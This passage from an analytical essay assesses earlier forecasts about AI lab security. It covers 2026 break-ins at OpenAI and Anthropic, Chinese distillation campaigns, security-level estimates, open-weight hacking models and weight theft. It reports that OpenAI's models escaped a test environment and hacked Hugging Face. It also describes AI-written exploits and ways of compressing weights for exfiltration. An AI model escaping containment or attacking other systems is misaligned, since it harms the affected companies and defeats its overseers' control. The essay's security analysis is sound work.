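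In July 2026 three researchers from the startup Hacktron AI, taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, got further into OpenAI than the 2023 hacker had. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that OpenAI's user forum ran on software called Discourse, which relied on an image-processing tool with a known flaw. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an attack that worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which scattered its data around the computer's memory. The next day the newly released Claude Opus 5 found a way round that protection.

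The researchers then took login tokens, the strings of characters that tell a website who a visitor is. These tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Through an employee's account the researchers could read files in "Monorepo", the repository that holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but reportedly not its model weights. OpenAI described what they read there as limited. (Deutscher dates the break-in to June. 张 gives July, two weeks after another incident that became public that month, so July is more likely.)

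That October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents run by Cathedral, a startup that sells security tools, had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which follows a Washington Post story, gives more detail. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach its code or weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12-hour figure does not include.

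Outside software caused a security problem for OpenAI in April 2026 too. Hackread reports that the company downloaded a tampered version of Axios, a widely used programming library, and had to replace the certificates used to verify that its Mac apps are genuine.

| Date | Company | Who was responsible | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | An employee | Trade secrets about AI and chips |
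| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker, by the company's account a private individual | Staff messages |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Attackers who tampered with outside software | The company replaced its Mac certificates |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Three security researchers using Claude | Private source code |
| Reported October 2026 | Anthropic | A security startup's AI agents | Sales, staff and IT records |

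These incidents only weakly support the claim that states would target the labs. Security researchers carried out the two deepest break-ins, and the Axios attackers may not have had AI labs in mind, since their attack would have reached any company that installed the library. No public case shows an intelligence service breaking into a frontier lab to take its models. A security expert quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* did say that state-backed groups and mercenaries were "aggressively targeting AI vendors", and may well be right.

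The cases also cluster in 2026. Attacks may be increasing, but some of the clustering could come from greater openness. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year, but in September 2026 it published a new disclosure policy along with previously undisclosed incidents.

### Copying through ordinary accounts

The better evidence of foreign interest concerns distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the six companies sent millions of requests, many through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a customer's location, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

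The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, rather than a supplement to their own research. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed it. Violating a rival's terms of use is also different from breaking into its systems.

Some details of the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates to R1 and V3. They also name GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI used, though OpenAI had publicly released that model's weights. These problems weaken the claims about particular models more than the general accusation, which covers six companies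 and several American developers.

Ladish and Heim expected governments to have their hackers target the labs once those governments saw the value of AGI. In the publicly known cases, Chinese companies took what they could get through the labs' customer interface, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies may have been able to get much of what they wanted without spies.

### How secure the labs have become

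In February 2024, Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. He called this an informed guess in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. At about the same time, Google DeepMind rated itself on its own scale of 0 to 4. According to *Situational Awareness*, it admitted to being at level 0, when about 1.5 would be needed to stop well-resourced criminals. The two ratings are compatible, although DeepMind's sounds much worse, because on either account a capable criminal group might have succeeded in stealing model weights.

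In May 2025, 15 months after Ladish's estimate, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Researchers at AI labs still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's scale rules out even at SL2.

The two estimates show little clear progress, though they are too rough to measure it. Neither Ladish nor Thiergart had inspected every lab, and both wanted the labs to do more. Their guesses are also not independent, because both used RAND's levels and knew many of the same people.

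Later evidence comes from individual companies. The protections that Anthropic activated that same month were meant for non-state attackers, which is roughly SL3 without full protection against insiders. The break-ins of 2026 only partly test such ratings. Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software, and Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity and cut off access the same day. Both facts count in the company's favour. But the Hacktron researchers chose to stop when they realised they might be handling sensitive data. An intruder who wanted the weights would have continued, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far such a person would have got.

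Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought outside software was a hard problem for many companies, but that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not fully followed the bounty programme's rules. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the American government, so it gains from alarming them.

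The claim about incentives has held up well. Thiergart found that security at most labs was at about the level Ladish had thought commercial motives might produce. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work only after two embarrassing incidents. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the review that followed found several serious problems. OpenAI's response fits Brundage's point about hacks that stay secret, since the company spent heavily once people found out.

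OpenAI paid the Hacktron team a $6,500 bounty for reporting a route to its algorithmic secrets. The going price for a single unknown browser flaw, by the figure given earlier, was about $500,000. Bounties reward honest people and were never meant to match what a foreign government would pay, but someone less honest would have had a strong reason to sell the route elsewhere.

### How long state-proof security is taking

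RAND wrote in 2024 that labs had to invest in security "starting today" if AI was going to advance quickly. Its upper estimate of five years to reach SL5 would put it in 2029, close to the SL5 task force's current date of 2028 or 2029. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late, which would mean it should have started around May 2022, when Ladish and Heim published their essay.

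So far, these dates are consistent both with security against state attackers taking years to build and with companies having postponed the work. Even an easy task will be finished late if hardly anybody is working on it. No lab has put a third of its budget into security, the share Ladish guessed would be necessary, and no government has paid for the crash programme that Nevo proposed.

AI could also shorten the work. The five-year estimate predates models that can find a way round a memory protection within a day. The same ability could help a lab test its defences or check its own code. It would help much less with secure buildings, or with chip features that designers have to plan long in advance.

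Situational Awareness gives one reason to worry less about the delay. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese government did not yet fully believe in AGI and so was not making its greatest effort. If so, a lab would need only to stay ahead of the espionage it actually faced, which might mean SL3 or SL4 for some years. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it requires a lab to know how hard a foreign intelligence service is trying, which the service will do its best to hide.

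### Why the absence of a known theft is weak evidence

In his 2024 talk, Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets, though the models of the time were not dangerous enough for the theft to be catastrophic. The investor Marc Andreessen, in a passage quoted in Situational Awareness, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but neither he nor Ladish cited a specific case.

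The lack of a publicly known theft of model weights does little to refute the warnings. A lab might not notice that someone had copied its weights, or might notice and not tell the public, just as OpenAI didn't publicly disclose a breach in 2023. A state that stole weights would also want to keep quiet, for the reasons Banerjee gives.

This rough calculation uses invented figures. Suppose the chance that a state has stolen frontier weights since 2023 is 50% before considering that no theft has come to light. If the public would hear about such a theft 20% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to 44%. If the public would hear 80% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. For a careful state thief, 20% seems much closer to the truth than 80%.

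Some thieves would have to reveal the theft, such as a criminal who demanded a ransom or an activist who posted the weights online, as LLaMA's leaker did. Banerjee also describes how a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and then try it on a suspicious rival product. This would expose a thief who sold public access to the stolen model, but not one who ran it in a government data centre. The lack of reported frontier model thefts since 2023 is therefore fairly good evidence that no one has stolen one and used it openly.

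The distillation campaigns are also some evidence against a secret theft of model weights. A company that had the weights of the latest Claude or GPT would have less need to buy subscriptions in bulk and disguise millions of requests. The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI released K3's weights in July. Moonshot AI evidently wanted Fable 5's answers enough to collect them within weeks, which suggests it had no copy of the model. But an intelligence service might not share a stolen model with a private company, or might have stolen an older one.

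### Less careful hands, without a theft

Karnofsky's claim that theft would hand frontier capability to someone less careful has not been tested directly. Much of the capability has instead spread through open-weight models. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete hacking tools on its own. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China write that the model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The American standards institute NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

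They concluded that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The gap in their example is only slightly shorter, at five months, but that is too short for the careful developer in the earlier example, who needed nine months of safety work. Even without a theft, the rival would deploy four months before that work was finished. A theft on the first day would shorten the developer's lead by four months, compared with 11 for a developer with a 12-month lead.

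Comparable hacking skill doesn't make the two models equal in other ways. In the summary of their findings, the committees do not name the developer that made the comparison. An American lab that competes with Zhipu might also have reasons to stress how dangerous Zhipu's model is.

There are signs of actual misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a smaller-scale version of the harm that people expected from stolen weights, but it required only a download, not a theft.

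The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are widespread in the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The models are hard to track because anyone can download one, change it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

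The essayists worried about American models ending up in China and wrote much less about Chinese models ending up in American software. The latter is a security concern because a model can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, so a company that builds on one depends on a supplier it can't easily check. The committees compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later provided $5 billion to remove. They are making a political case for American alternatives, and the comparison is imperfect. Huawei could update the equipment it had sold, while a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep that version as long as it likes.

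It has also become harder to call the labs "careful". In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was an internal research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI lost control of the models without any theft, and it was one of the companies whose weights the essayists wanted to protect.

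Karnofsky's argument still holds despite the incident, because a developer can make a serious mistake and yet be more careful than whoever would steal from it. OpenAI did at least disclose the incident, bring in outside evaluators and lock the prototype away. But the incident makes it less certain that keeping a model inside a lab protects everyone else from it.

### Who publishes less

In 2022, Ladish expected labs to publish less as the dangers became clearer. By June 2024, according to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and outside academics had little part in frontier progress. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was in a position to know, but he gives no figures for how many papers the labs published.

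Labs now also hide some of their models' output from paying customers. A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers, is useful for training a rival model, and the agencies list extracting these traces among the Chinese companies' methods. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Xint had found a way to move reasoning traces between OpenAI's models. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

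Chinese developers have gone the other way and published the weights of many models. DeepSeek even described its training costs in a technical report, though the agencies call its figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Ladish was right about the labs he had in mind, but he did not foresee that their strongest foreign rivals would gain a following by giving models away.

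Aschenbrenner also expected the frontier to pull away from open models, and American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. That prediction has held up poorly so far, as Epoch AI has since estimated that China lags by seven months on average. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or they may have been worth less than he thought because rivals could rediscover the methods or learn from the finished models. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

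### What the essays underrated

Muehlhauser mentioned distillation in April 2023, when he suggested limits on customer access, but the early essayists generally assumed that a model stays with its owner unless somebody steals it. That overstated what security alone could achieve. Even if a lab had kept every weight safe, its rivals would still have learned a great deal from millions of its model's answers. The agencies' remedies include sharing information between companies about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, neither of which has much to do with guarding weights.

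The shrinking lead also changes why security matters. Thiergart argued in 2025 that if China caught up, each side would have more reason to sabotage the other. A covert attack on a training run could set the victim back by weeks, which might be enough to decide the race. The essayists mentioned sabotage but wrote mostly about theft. In Thiergart's view, a lab would need very strong security even if its models were no longer worth stealing.

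Ladish and Heim recognized that code-writing models might help hackers, but they wrote mainly about teams of skilled humans. In May 2025, Thiergart called it a new milestone that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. By April 2026, Hackread was reporting that a lone hacker had used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to take hundreds of millions of Mexican citizens' records from nine government agencies.

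This undermines RAND's method of sorting attackers by people, time and money. Three people with AI subscriptions reached OpenAI's private code within days, probably while spending far less than a state could. Criminals can buy access to similar AI tools for as little as $800, according to figures 张 cites from the security company ThreatDown, which is within the $1,000 RAND allowed an amateur. The Hacktron researchers were professionals who knew where to look, so an amateur with the same tools might still have failed. But a lab that reached SL2 in 2024 by planning for one skilled person working for several weeks may now have to defend against a much stronger attack from that same person.

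In the earlier illustration of 20 routes into a lab, an attacker with a 5% chance on each route got in 64% of the time. If AI doubles the chance on every route to 10%, that figure rises to 88%. AI agents can also try all 20 routes overnight, including the dull ones that a human expert would skip.

Writing for Epoch AI, Barry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led the organization to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

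Defenders gained too. Discourse fixed the flaw in its forum software on the day it heard about it. An American lab's escaped models had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes investigating the attack with an AI model running on its own machines, so that the attackers' data and the passwords in it never left the company. It used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whose next release alarmed Congress.

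Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes. The flaw that let Hacktron in had been public, with a fix available, for about a year. A human attacker might never have checked whether OpenAI's forum software still contained it. Ladish and Heim's plainest advice in 2022 was to keep software up to date, and cheap automated attackers have made it more urgent, including for suppliers a lab doesn't control.

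Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress a model before sending it out. If a thief could shrink two terabytes tenfold, a limit of five gigabytes a day on outgoing data would delay the theft by 40 days instead of 400. A model's size is the best natural defence its weights have, and a lab that sets its limits by the full size of the file may have much less time than it thinks.

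### The five claims

| Claim | Evidence since 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States would increasingly target AI labs | Six Chinese companies distilled American models, probably with their government's knowledge; a Google engineer stole secrets to China's benefit; no public case of an intelligence service breaking into a frontier lab for its models | Right about the interest; a rise in state break-ins is unproven |
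| Commercial incentives would not produce state-proof security | Estimates put most labs between SL2 and SL3 in 2024 and near SL3 in 2025; OpenAI moved engineers to defence only after public incidents | Right so far |
| Building it would take years | The SL5 task force expects 2028 or 2029 | Probably right, but nobody has yet made a full effort |
| Theft would put frontier capability in less careful hands | No known theft; an open-weight model matched a restricted American one at hacking within about five months | Untested; much of the capability spread without theft |
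| Labs would publish less | Leading American labs stopped publishing their main advances; Chinese developers released weights freely | Right about the leading American labs, wrong about the field as a whole |
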